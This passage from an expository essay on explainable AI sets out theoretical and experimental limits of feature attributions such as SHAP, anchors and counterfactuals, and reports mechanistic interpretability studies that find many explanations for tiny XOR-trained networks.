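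The theorem therefore matters mainly for models that write text or draw pictures. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a person reading without stopping would get through about 4 billion bits a year. A small language model's parameters and source code together explain it completely faithfully, but the parameters take up 28 billion bits even after heavy compression, so reading them would take seven years. The theorem does not cover slightly unfaithful explanations, which might be much shorter. Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations are always incomplete. That is reasonable advice for chatbots, but it does not follow from the theorem for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome.

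### When an explanation is informative

Most people who receive an explanation get a few SHAP values or a counterfactual, which nobody expects to describe the whole model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, revised in November 2026, Günther, Szabados and colleagues ask whether such explanations narrow down the model's behaviour at all.

The user starts with a class F of models that she considers possible. Once she sees the prediction for a person x₀, she can discard every model that would have predicted something else, which leaves the class F_predict. Once she sees the explanation, she can also discard the models for which that explanation would be wrong, which leaves F_explain. To compare the two classes, draw a random sample S of other people and list every combination of predictions that the models in each class can give them. Call the lists F_predict|S and F_explain|S.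 The explanation is informative if, for large enough samples,

Pr(F_explain|S is strictly smaller than F_predict|S) > 0.

The explanation has to rule out at least one pattern of predictions for other people that the prediction alone allowed. Ruling out a few models is not enough if the remaining ones can still produce every such pattern.

The loan table passes this test. Suppose a user knows that the model has two yes-or-no features, that all four rows are equally common, and that scores lie between 0 and 1. If she learns only that an applicant with a job and no debt scored 0.90, she learns nothing about the other three rows. If she also sees the two SHAP shares of 0.125, she can work out that applicants with neither a job nor a debt get the same score, s, as applicants with both, and that applicants with a debt and no job get 1.70 − 2s. This leaves one unknown number instead of three, and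 s must lie between 0.35 and 0.85. The true value is 0.60, but a table with s = 0.70 would have produced the same shares. A user who already has the table learns nothing from the shares, because her class F contains only one model.

Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for any grid with k steps on each of d inputs, provided that every cell contains some people. Subtracting the SHAP shares from the prediction gives the average output. A sample with somebody in every cell fixes all the outputs, and the known average rules out any combination of outputs with a different average. The sample must be larger when there are more inputs. Besides the applicant, it must include at least 3 people for the loan table, 99 for two inputs with ten steps each, and almost 10 billion for ten such inputs.

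### Models with no limit on their complexity

The results change when features vary continuously and the user knows of no limit on the model's complexity. Many of the results concern decision trees, which sort people by a series of threshold tests such as "income above £30,000". A tree's depth is the largest number of tests anyone takes before reaching an output.

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
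|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with limited steepness | Functions whose steepness is limited and changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision between 0 and 1 | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision 1 | | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | Trees of any depth, continuous functions | Trees of limited depth; functions of limited steepness, if the counterfactual's score is also given |
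| Nearest counterfactual | | Trees of any depth, continuous functions |

A gradient lists how steeply the output rises or falls with each feature at the applicant's position. If the model is linear, the prediction and the gradient determine the whole function. But if the model's output can vary over arbitrarily small distances, the gradient can't be used to infer anyone else's prediction. Given any finite sample of other people, we can change the function only within a ball around the applicant that contains none of them, giving it the reported slope at the applicant's position without changing the predictions for the others.

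Limiting how fast the slope can change helps prevent this. Limiting the steepness alone does not, because the slope can still swing from one value to another over a tiny distance. If the slope changes at a rate of at most β, then with one input and a slope of s, a step of size t changes the output by at least st − βt²/2. If s is 0.4 and β is 0.2, any step shorter than 4 raises the output. Günther and colleagues show that an explainer can also restore information by reporting a radius within which the gradient changes at no more than a stated rate.

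SHAP uses more of the model than a gradient does, but it fails for a similar reason. Its values depend on the average output and on the model's outputs at points that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. When features are continuous, nobody in a random sample shares one. A deep enough tree can therefore put a tiny box around each sampled person, assign that person any output, and correct the average elsewhere, all without changing the applicant's SHAP values. This construction does not work if the model gives everybody the highest permitted output, because SHAP then reveals that the average is at its maximum, so every output must be too. The theorem needs to exclude that case or assume that outputs have no upper limit. The construction also does not work for the loan table, because half of all applicants share the applicant's job status.

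Limiting a tree's depth restores information because it limits how many separate regions the tree can have. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight. If a sample uses all eight, the tree has no spare region in which to correct its average, so some combinations of predictions contradict the reported SHAP values. Similarly, with a counterfactual, the applicant's own prediction takes up one region, which leaves seven for other people. For some arrangements of people, fitting the counterfactual takes up another region, which leaves only six.

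None of these negative proofs depends on the model having many inputs. Even a decision tree whose only feature is income can have any number of thresholds.

### Two inputs that are always equal

SHAP can be uninformative even on a grid if some combinations of inputs never occur. Suppose a model receives two features, A and B, that are always equal, perhaps because two departments recorded the same fact. Half the population has (0, 0) and half has (1, 1). The model outputs −0.5 for the first group and 0.5 for the second, so its average output is zero.

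The version of SHAP that draws unrevealed features from the whole population uses the model's outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1), although no such person exists. For someone with (1, 1), A's share is 0.25 + (f(1, 0) − f(0, 1))/4. Two models that give the same output for every real person can therefore produce different shares. With a model that outputs 0 for both impossible inputs, A and B get 0.25 each. With a model that outputs 1 for (1, 0) and −1 for (0, 1), A gets 0.75 and B gets −0.25.

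Günther and colleagues prove the general result for two equal inputs with any number of steps. Whatever outputs the model gives to real people, one can choose its outputs for impossible people to produce the reported SHAP values, so those values don't rule out any outputs for real people. The theorem assumes that the user already knows the average output. Otherwise SHAP would be informative, because the sum of its values would reveal that average.

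### Anchors, counterfactuals and certainty

A perfect anchor is informative however complicated the model is. If everyone with an income above £40,000 and no debt gets the same decision, the user knows the decision for everyone in that region. The nearest counterfactual gives a similar guarantee, because everyone closer to the applicant than the counterfactual must get the same decision as she does. In practice, search programs find a nearby point with a different decision but can't guarantee that it is the nearest. Such a point reveals the decision only at that point, unless the user also knows something about the model, such as how quickly its score can change. Suppose scores run from −1 to 1, the bank approves anyone above zero, and the model is L-Lipschitz with L = 0.5. A counterfactual with a score of 0.2 then guarantees approval for everyone within a distance of 0.4 from it.

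An explanation is "uninformative" here if it doesn't let the user rule anything out with certainty about a finite group of other people. By this demanding definition, an anchor with a precision of 0.95 is uninformative, because it has exceptions and a deep tree can place them exactly where the sampled people are. But a user who meets a random person covered by the anchor can still expect the same decision 19 times out of 20, which most people would call information. SHAP likewise reveals the average output exactly. Günther and colleagues leave arguments from high probability to future work.

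Collecting more explanations does not help by this standard. The negative results hold for any finite number of gradients, SHAP explanations or counterfactuals, and for any finite number of anchors that do not overlap. Two imperfect anchors that overlap might combine into a perfect one. A limit on the model's complexity helps only if the user knows about it. If a bank uses a shallow tree but keeps its depth secret, applicants are no better off than if the tree were deep. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can be useful hints for debugging, and they regard informativeness as a minimum requirement, not as proof that an explanation is useful.

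### Reading a direction from an attribution

An applicant usually has a more specific question, such as whether a higher income would raise her score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, 2022) study whether she can answer it from an attribution. Their main theorem covers methods that are both linear and complete in the additive sense, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if, in a model without interactions, it gives each feature the share that feature would get on its own.

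The difficulty arises even with one input. Suppose a model scores people by income alone and gives an applicant 0.70, while the population average is 0.50. Any complete method must assign the whole difference, 0.20, to income. That share is the same whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her score.

The general theorem treats the question as a test between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling. Let sensitivity and specificity be the lowest probabilities, over all models with each behaviour, that the user identifies it correctly. For any way of reading the attribution,

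sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

and a coin toss already achieves 1. The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously, that the baseline includes values some distance from the applicant's, and that the class of models includes functions made of straight pieces, as neural networks can be. The proof keeps the model fixed near the applicant and bends it elsewhere until the attribution takes any chosen value. A rising model and a falling one can then have identical attributions. Limiting the steepness does not rescue these methods. This is compatible with Günther and colleagues' positive results, since an explanation can exclude some behaviour without settling the direction the applicant cares about.

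Bilodeau and colleagues note that the result extends to discrete features with more than a few values, which leaves out yes-or-no features. The sign of a share can mislead for yes-or-no features too. Suppose the four kinds of applicant are equally common and score 0.60 with neither a job nor a debt, 0.50 with only a job, 0.10 with only a debt, and 0.80 with both. For the applicant with only a job, SHAP gives the job a share of +0.05, although she would have scored higher without it. The table has only four rows, so anyone who has it can catch the error.

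A worst-case theorem does not show how often attributions fail in practice. For the one-input models ax^n − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, Bilodeau and colleagues state that the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. But the rate depends on the baseline and can be lower than they state. When n is 2, the sign is wrong about 31% of the time if the baseline is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability, but only about 2% of the time if the baseline is always 0.8, which also meets their stated condition.

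The experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues are better evidence. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular (most with roughly ten features) and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they checked whether one could tell from the attributions if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, such as gradients, sometimes did much better on the tabular data but not on the images. They suspect that the tabular models were simple enough for the local slope to indicate a feature's effect fairly well.

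### Asking the model directly

Someone who can run the model can test its behaviour directly instead of inferring it from an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated queries can detect whether a model of limited steepness responds to a feature, but the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features tested together. Suppose the limit on steepness, L, is 1 and the user wants at least a 90% chance of detecting an output change of 0.01 when inputs move by up to 0.05. By their formula, five queries are enough for one feature, while they put the number for ten features together at roughly 20,000.

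With two inputs, a user can map the whole model. If L is 1 and both inputs run from 0 to 1, the 100 queries in the earlier grid are enough to estimate every output to within 0.07, without SHAP or counterfactuals. An auditor with access to a bank's model could do this in seconds, though a refused applicant usually could not.

Without a limit on steepness, a grid of queries can miss how a model behaves even when it has only one input. A model might approve applicants only if their income in pounds is an even number, and an auditor who queried it at a hundred round thousands would see only approvals. Since banks record incomes in whole pounds, the auditor could instead try all 100,000 values below £100,000. A second feature with as many values would bring the total to 10 billion combinations, the same number as ten features with ten values each.

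## Two-input problems worked by hand

When a model has two to four inputs with a few values each, anyone can write out its whole rule and compare an attribution with it. If the two disagree, the cause can't be random sampling or the model's complexity. Several critics of attribution methods therefore argue from examples of this size.

### Two loan models with the same attribution

Suppose a second bank uses the same two features as the original loan model, a steady job (J) and existing debt (D), but a different rule.

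| Steady job (J) | Existing debt (D) | Original model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Both models output 0.90 for the applicant with a job and no debt, and both average 0.65 if the four kinds of applicant are equally common. SHAP also explains both predictions the same way, attributing 0.125 to the job and 0.125 to the absence of debt. In the new model, whichever fact we learn first raises the expected output from 0.65 to 0.775, and the other raises it to 0.90.

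Now suppose both banks approve applicants who score at least 0.62, and she loses her job. The original model gives her 0.60, so the bank using it refuses her. The new model gives her 0.65, so the other bank approves her. The same happens if she keeps the job but takes on a debt. She could not have predicted the different decisions from the two explanations, because they were identical.

The new model follows the formula 0.65 + 0.25J − 0.25D, so a job adds 0.25 whether or not the applicant has a debt. In the original model a job adds 0.30 without a debt and 0.10 with one. The size of the interaction is the difference between those two effects:

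I = f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) − f(1, 0) + f(0, 0)

This is −0.20 for the original model and zero for the new one. To see how SHAP allocates it, we can split the applicant's score into the overall average, a main effect for each feature, and a remainder due to the combination of features. A feature's main effect is the average output for people who share the applicant's value of that feature, minus the overall average. In the original model, people with a job average 0.75, so the main effect of having a job is 0.10. Having no debt has the same main effect.

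| | Average | Job | No debt | Combination | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| New model | 0.65 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.90 |

Statisticians call this split a functional decomposition. SHAP divides the combination's 0.05 equally between the two features, so a feature with an effect of 0.10 on its own gets 0.10 + 0.025 = 0.125. Someone who sees only the 0.125 can't tell how much of it came from the feature alone and how much from the combination.

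### XOR

A model can also consist entirely of an interaction. The function XOR, short for "exclusive or", outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose a bank asks applicants on two forms whether they have a job, and flags an application if the answers differ. Let A and B be the two answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If all four combinations are equally common, the bank flags half the applications with A = 1 and half of those with A = 0. The same holds for B, so neither answer alone helps predict whether the bank flags the application, although the two together determine it.

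For an application with A = 1 and B = 0, whichever answer we learn first leaves the expected output at 0.5, and the second raises it to 1. SHAP averages over both orders, so each answer gets 0.25. Both main effects are zero, so these shares come entirely from the combination of answers. The additive formula 0.5 + 0.5A − 0.5B gives the same output, average and shares for this application. But if the applicant changes one answer, XOR falls to 0 while the additive formula falls only to 0.5. If she changes both, XOR is 1 again and the additive formula gives 0.

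In XOR, A = 1 gets a share of +0.25 when B is 0 and −0.25 when B is 1. A has no general effect, so collecting more explanations won't reveal one. Researchers often train very small networks on XOR because no weighted sum of its inputs can reproduce it.

### A feature that cancels noise

Attributions can mislead even when the inputs don't interact in the rule. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses a model that must recover a signal z, either −1 or 1, from two measurements. One is the signal plus noise, x₁ = z + η, and the other is the noise alone, x₂ = η. Since x₁ − x₂ = z, a linear model with weights (1, −1) recovers the signal exactly. The table shows the simplest case, in which the noise is also −1 or 1 and all four combinations of signal and noise are equally common.

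| Signal z | Noise η | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who sees only x₁ knows the signal when x₁ is −2 or 2 but has to guess when it is 0, and so is right 75% of the time. Someone who sees only x₂ is right 50% of the time, and someone who sees both can always be right. This makes x₂ a suppressor variable, a feature unrelated to the target that improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

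*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model uses age to correct the reading. Suppose normal pressure is 100 plus half the patient's age. A reading of 140 is then 20 above normal for a patient of 40 and exactly normal for a patient of 80. The model will predict a lower risk for the older patient, even though the disease is equally common at every age.

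Most attribution methods give the suppressor some credit. In the third row of the table, x₁ = 0, x₂ = −1 and the output is 1. Both features average zero, so the version of SHAP that fills in unrevealed features from the whole population gives x₁ a share of 0 and x₂, which carries no information about the signal, a share of 1. The version that fills them in from similar cases gives each feature 0.5, because knowing either feature alone leaves the expected output at zero.

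Permutation importance measures how much a model's squared error rises when an analyst shuffles one feature's values among the cases:

E[(Y − f(x with x_j shuffled))²] − E[(Y − f(x))²]

Shuffling x₂ means subtracting some other case's noise, η′, so the output becomes z + η − η′ and the average squared error rises from 0 to 2. Shuffling x₁ also destroys the signal and raises the error to 4. Wilming and colleagues derive the general result for noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ in the two features and a correlation of c between them. The best linear weights are then α and −αcs₁/s₂, where α only sets the scale, and the importances are

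x₁: 2α + 2α²c²s₁²

x₂: 2α²c²s₁²

In the table, α, c, s₁ and s₂ are all 1, which gives 4 and 2 again. The suppressor's importance is zero only if the noise in the two features is uncorrelated, because x₂ then can't cancel any of the noise in x₁ and the model gives it zero weight.

The covariance "pattern" does better here. It multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the features, which is the same as taking each feature's covariance with the output:

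a_j = Cov(x_j, f(x))

For x₂ this covariance is αcs₁s₂ − (αcs₁/s₂)s₂² = 0, whatever the correlation. For x₁, Wilming and colleagues give αs₁²(1 − c²), which omits the variance of the signal. The full covariance is α(1 + s₁²(1 − c²)), which equals 1 in the table.

| Method | What it reports | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the output | 1 | −1 |
| Setting a weight to zero | Rise in squared error | 2 | 1 |
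| Permutation importance | Rise in squared error | 4 | 2 |
| SHAP, whole population | Share in the third row's output | 0 | 1 |
| SHAP, similar cases | Share in the third row's output | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nearest counterfactual | Change that brings the third row's output to zero | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Covariance pattern | Covariance with the output | 1 | 0 |
| FIRM | Spread of the average output across the feature's values | 0.71 | 0 |

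Wilming and colleagues show that integrated gradients, partial dependence plots and LIME, which fits a simple model around one case, also credit x₂. They say the covariance pattern and FIRM succeed because both use the correlations in the training data. That can't be the whole explanation, since the second version of SHAP uses those correlations too. Ignoring low scores doesn't solve the problem, because if x₂ recorded the noise at half strength, the model would need a weight of −2 on it, twice the size of the weight on x₁.

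### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about whether crediting x₂ is an error. Some want an attribution to be true to the model, and by that standard the credit is correct, because the model gives x₂ a weight of −1 and predicts less accurately without it. If an engineer removed the second sensor because x₂ scored zero, the model would no longer predict perfectly.

Haufe and colleagues want attributions to be true to the data. They propose the "statistical association property", which requires that a feature receive credit only if it is statistically associated with the target. They argue that people tend to assume this already when they use explanations to check a model against expert knowledge, look for scientific discoveries or choose a treatment. A doctor who learns that age counted heavily in a prediction may wrongly conclude that age affects the disease or that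 the model is faulty.

Knowing that a model computes x₁ − x₂ is not enough to know how x₂ is related to the target. In the earlier example, x₂ only corrects for noise. Someone's monthly savings are also x₁ − x₂, her income minus her spending, but here both features are related to the target, and x₂ is a cause of low savings. The weights are the same in both cases, so only the data can distinguish them. For this reason, Haufe and colleagues say that models simple enough to read, such as linear models and decision trees, share the limitations of attribution methods.

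The two camps also have different changes in mind. Editing only the entry for x₂ changes the output, but a change in the noise itself moves x₁ and x₂ together and leaves the output the same. An applicant who lies on a form makes the first kind of change. The second kind happens when a patient gets older, at least if her blood pressure rises as expected.

XOR shows a drawback of requiring a statistical association. Each input is statistically independent of the output, so neither counts as important under this requirement, although the two together determine the output. The covariance pattern and FIRM would give both inputs zero. Wilming and colleagues leave interacting features out of their analysis. They also acknowledge that real suppressors are rarely completely unrelated to the target, and that it is then unclear what the correct importance would be.

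Crediting x₂ therefore describes the model correctly but is misleading about the data. Haufe and colleagues go further, saying that a high score for a protected attribute, such as race or sex, need not mean that the model "uses" it, since the model may only be removing irrelevant variation. That is hard to accept in an audit for discrimination, because two patients with the same blood pressure still get different scores because of their ages, even if the model uses age only to make this correction.

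### An irrelevant feature with the largest share

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva, computer scientists who study explanations based on formal logic, make the more serious argument that SHAP can mislead people about the model itself, even when the inputs are independent. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the model's output. Such a set is a perfect anchor. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

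*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) works through a function of four yes-or-no inputs that outputs 1 only if x₁ is 0 and exactly one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ is 1. For example, a bank might run three checks on each application and send it to a second reader only if the applicant has not withdrawn (x₁ = 0) and exactly one check raises an objection.

If an application is still live and has no objections, all four inputs are 0. The output is 0, meaning no second reader. One objection from any check would change the output, so all three checks are relevant. The three clean checks guarantee the output whether or not the application is withdrawn, so x₁ is irrelevant.

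We calculate the SHAP share of x₁ by treating all 16 input combinations as equally likely. In a random order of four features, x₁ is equally likely to come after none, one, two or all three of the checks.

| Checks already revealed | Average output before revealing x₁ | Average output after revealing x₁ = 0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1875 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
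| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average of the four changes is 0.1719, which is the irrelevant feature's share. The four shares must add up to 0 − 0.1875, and the three checks are interchangeable, so each check gets −0.1198. The irrelevant feature therefore has the largest share.

The table also shows where the 0.1719 comes from. Learning that the application is live makes a second reader more likely while the result of at least one check is unknown, but makes no difference once all the results are in. SHAP averages over both situations, although the person reading the explanation already has all the results. Marques-Silva and Huang reject the interpretation that the positive sign shows x₁ pushing against the output of 0, because x₁ neither helps to keep the output at 0 nor helps to change it.

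The opposite error can occur with only two inputs if the outputs can be numbers other than 0 and 1. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example of a model that outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs −0.5 if x₂ = 0 and 1.5 if x₂ = 1. For the input (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the output, yet SHAP assigns 0 to x₁ and 0.25 to x₂. Learning x₁ first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, while learning it after x₂ lowers it from 1.25 to 1, so the two changes average to zero.

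*Explainability is Not a Game*, the version of the argument in *Communications of the ACM*, describes a college that predicts how many extra-curricular activities each student will take up. The model predicts one for every honours student and uses household and field of study only for other students. For an honours student from an urban household who studies science, the shares are zero for honours status, 0.08 for household and −0.5 for field of study.

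### How often the ranking goes wrong

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features, each with 16 possible inputs. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one input. Across all the roughly one million pairs of a function and an input, this happens in 10%. An irrelevant feature has the largest share of all for at least one input in 1.9% of the functions, but in only about one in 630 of the pairs.

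Adding inputs doesn't remove the problem. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for every even number of inputs from four up, there are yes-or-no functions where Shapley values give an irrelevant input a non-zero share and a relevant input a share of zero for the same prediction.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, also trained decision trees on six benchmark datasets with six to ten yes-or-no features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for between 3% and 59% of the possible inputs, depending on the dataset. But the datasets are logic puzzles, such as deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and their features interact far more than one would expect in a bank's records. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI: Additional Evidence* (2023) includes an example closer to practice,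 a published decision tree that diagnoses a disease from nine features, such as age, vomiting and neck stiffness. The same problem occurred for 151 of the tree's 768 possible inputs, though that count weights every combination of symptoms equally, even those that few patients have.

### Repairs and replies

In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva proposed replacing SHAP with a measure that lists every minimal sufficient set and ranks features by how often they appear, with more weight on the smaller sets. Irrelevant features then always score zero, but the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of features. A year later, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, argued that Shapley's formula was not at fault. They blamed the quantity that SHAP feeds into it, the expected output when some features are known, and proposed alternatives. One of these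 is

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise.

With this change, the withdrawn-or-live feature in the second-reader example scores 0 and each check scores 1/3. In the two-input example, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0, as the critics think they should.

The repaired scores are still the same for both loan models. With a threshold of 0.62, the original model approves the applicant only because she has both a job and no debt, whereas in the new model either fact would be enough. Approval is therefore guaranteed once the second feature in the order is added in the original model, and once the first is added in the new one. Averaged over both orders, each feature scores 0.5 in either model. The list of minimal sufficient sets does differ, with one set of two features for the original model and two sets of one feature each for the new one. The repaired scores also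 have no sign, and for a numerical output the user has to decide how large a change counts as a different output.

Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP's rankings with those of nuSHAP, a program that estimates the repaired scores, on eleven datasets. They measured overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, giving more weight to the top few features. The average overlap was 0.84 for the iris flower dataset, which has four measurements, and about zero for images of handwritten digits. The experiment shows that the choice between the two definitions matters in practice. It can't show which ranking is better, because it has no independent standard to judge them against.

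SHAP's users have mostly defended it by pointing to its record. Létoffé and colleagues quote one defence that cites its "demonstrated effectiveness", its part in discoveries published in leading journals, and more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper. They answer that a popular method is not necessarily rigorous, and they want researchers to reassess the main conclusions of studies that relied on SHAP. Other researchers have suggested asking experts in the relevant field to check SHAP's results, but Létoffé and colleagues consider this check error-prone for complex models.

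A better defence of SHAP starts from its definition, which guarantees a share of zero only to a feature that never changes the expected output at any point in any order. Knowing that an application is live does change the expected output, so a share of 0.1719 is consistent with the definition. On this view, the critics have shown that SHAP does not measure sufficiency, which it was never designed to do. The defence works mathematically, but anyone who accepts it can no longer read a large share as "this is why you got this decision". A sufficient set gives users that kind of explanation.

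### Reporting the interactions

An analyst can recover much of the information lost in the loan example by reporting the interaction as a separate number. Unlike "0.125 and 0.125", the explanation "job 0.10, no debt 0.10, combination 0.05" distinguishes the original model from the new one. With two yes-or-no features, the average, the two main effects and the interaction together determine all four rows of the table, so they describe the rule completely, but this explanation is as long as the table itself. Ten features have 1,013 possible interactions, 45 of them between pairs, so an analyst has to leave most of them out.

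A single figure can warn readers about what an additive explanation omits. If the features are independent, the variance of the model's output is the sum of the variances of its main effects and its interactions, and the share due to main effects is the most that any additive summary can capture. In the original loan model, each main effect is 0.10 above or below zero and the combination is 0.05 above or below, so the share is

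(0.10² + 0.10²) / (0.10² + 0.10² + 0.05²) = 0.02 / 0.0225 = 89%

| Model | Share of variation that an additive summary captures |
|---|---|
| New loan model | 100% |
| Original loan model | 89% |
| Létoffé and colleagues' two-input model | 56% |
| Second-reader rule | 31% |
| XOR | 0% |

An approximation can capture a high share of a model's variation and still make wrong decisions. The best additive approximation to the original loan model gives 0.65 to applicants with neither a job nor a debt and to applicants with both. The model gives them 0.60, so with a threshold of 0.62 the approximation makes the wrong decision for half the applicants, despite capturing 89% of the variation. The share also depends on the population. If nobody has both a job and a debt, the formula 0.60 + 0.30J − 0.10D fits every real applicant exactly and the share rises to 100%, even though the model hasn't changed.

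The figure also doesn't help with suppressors, because x₁ − x₂ is additive. For these, an analyst can report each feature's weight next to its covariance with the target. A weight of −1 and a covariance of 0 for x₂ means that the model relies on x₂ even though x₂ alone predicts nothing.

Hand-built examples prove that these failures are possible, but their inventors chose the numbers to produce them. The exhaustive count of four-input functions is also a poor guide to practice, because it treats every function as equally likely. In those functions, main effects account for an average of 4/15 (27%) of the variation, compared with 89% in the original loan model. Models fitted to real records may or may not be much closer to additive than those functions. A bank that can run its model on its own applicants can estimate the main effects' share directly.

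## Tiny networks examined exhaustively

A person can write out a two-input model's rule without knowing how the program computes it. Anyone who has a neural network's file can inspect every step of its arithmetic, so a network with two inputs and a few dozen connections ought to be the easiest kind to explain. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability attempt such explanations by looking inside a trained network for a simpler algorithm that people can follow.

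Each unit, or neuron, in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the total. The output is the neuron's activation. The most common function, ReLU, replaces a negative total with zero. Training sets the network's parameters, which are the weights and any constants that the neurons add.

### Two ways to search for an explanation

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ask whether the field's own standards single out one explanation of a network. For them, an explanation must state which algorithm the network carries out and where in the network each step happens. They trained small networks on logic gates with two yes-or-no inputs, starting with XOR. XOR can be built from simpler gates in several ways, such as "A or B, and not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Their outputs match on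 every input, so only looking inside the network could show which one it uses.

Researchers who start with the "where" look for a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the full network's answers when they delete everything else, and then interpret its neurons. To interpret a neuron, Méloux and colleagues choose a cutoff, count activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0, and find a logic gate that links the neuron's value to the values of the neurons feeding it. An interpretation is consistent if the gates give the right value at every neuron for every input.

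Other researchers first choose an algorithm, then look for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. Suppose the algorithm computes "A or B" and "not both A and B", then outputs 1 if both results are 1. On the input (0, 0), the "or" step gives 0, so the algorithm outputs 0. If we replace that step's value with the 1 it gives on the input (1, 0), the output changes to 1. If a neuron holds the "or" value, copying its activation from the (1, 0) run into the (0, 0) run should also change the network's output to 1. The four possible inputs make 16 such pairs, and the score is the share of pairs on which the algorithm and the network give the same output after the swap.

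### Counting the explanations of one network

The first XOR network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and 18 connections, few enough for a computer to try every subnetwork. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, about 45,500 in total. When they started from candidate algorithms instead, they tested only two and found 159 ways of locating them in the network with a perfect score, including at least one for each algorithm.

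These totals include many near-duplicates. For another XOR network, the paper lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit. In half of them, one first-layer neuron (P) is 1 unless both inputs are 1, and the other (Q) is 1 only if both inputs are 0.

| Inputs | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One of each | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | 0 | 0 |

No input produces P = 0 and Q = 1, so "P or Q" has the same value as P alone on every input. Yet the two are listed as separate interpretations of a later neuron. An engineer could tell them apart only by forcing the neurons to P = 0 and Q = 1. If we compare interpretations only by the values they give the neurons on the four possible inputs, the 24 reduce to six.

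The six disagree. P's activation is low when both inputs are 1, higher when one is, and highest when neither is. A cutoff between the lower two levels makes P a "not both" gate, while a cutoff between the upper two makes it a "neither" gate. Both cutoffs lead to consistent interpretations. Some of the ambiguity therefore comes from forcing three levels into a yes-or-no value. An explanation that allowed three values could describe P as tracking how many inputs are 1.

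Two circuits are also counted as different even if one merely contains an extra connection that never changes the answer, so the figure of 45,500 overstates the number of substantially different explanations. But a single pair of incompatible explanations is enough to show that the standards don't guarantee a unique one.

### Larger networks and several tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match for an algorithm. The circuit figures are lower bounds because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's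 components.

Training one network on several gates reduced the number of explanations for each gate. In networks with three neurons per hidden layer, that number fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then showed no clear change. Méloux and colleagues had expected the fall because a network trained on more tasks has less spare capacity. Large networks usually perform many tasks, so counts from single-task networks may exaggerate the problem.

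They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones in images of 784 pixels. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 perfect circuits. Each of these still works when joined to all the earlier layers, so the whole network has at least 3,209 circuits. But they all share the same first 117,120 connections and differ only in the last 21. The experiment shows that the ambiguity can persist in a larger network, but not that such a network has thousands of very different explanations.

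### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues allow that a network can have several good explanations if we judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict and control the network. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

Finding a single explanation requires stricter standards. Choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation. They see more promise in causal abstraction, a theory that requires an explanation to account for the whole network and to justify every part it leaves out.

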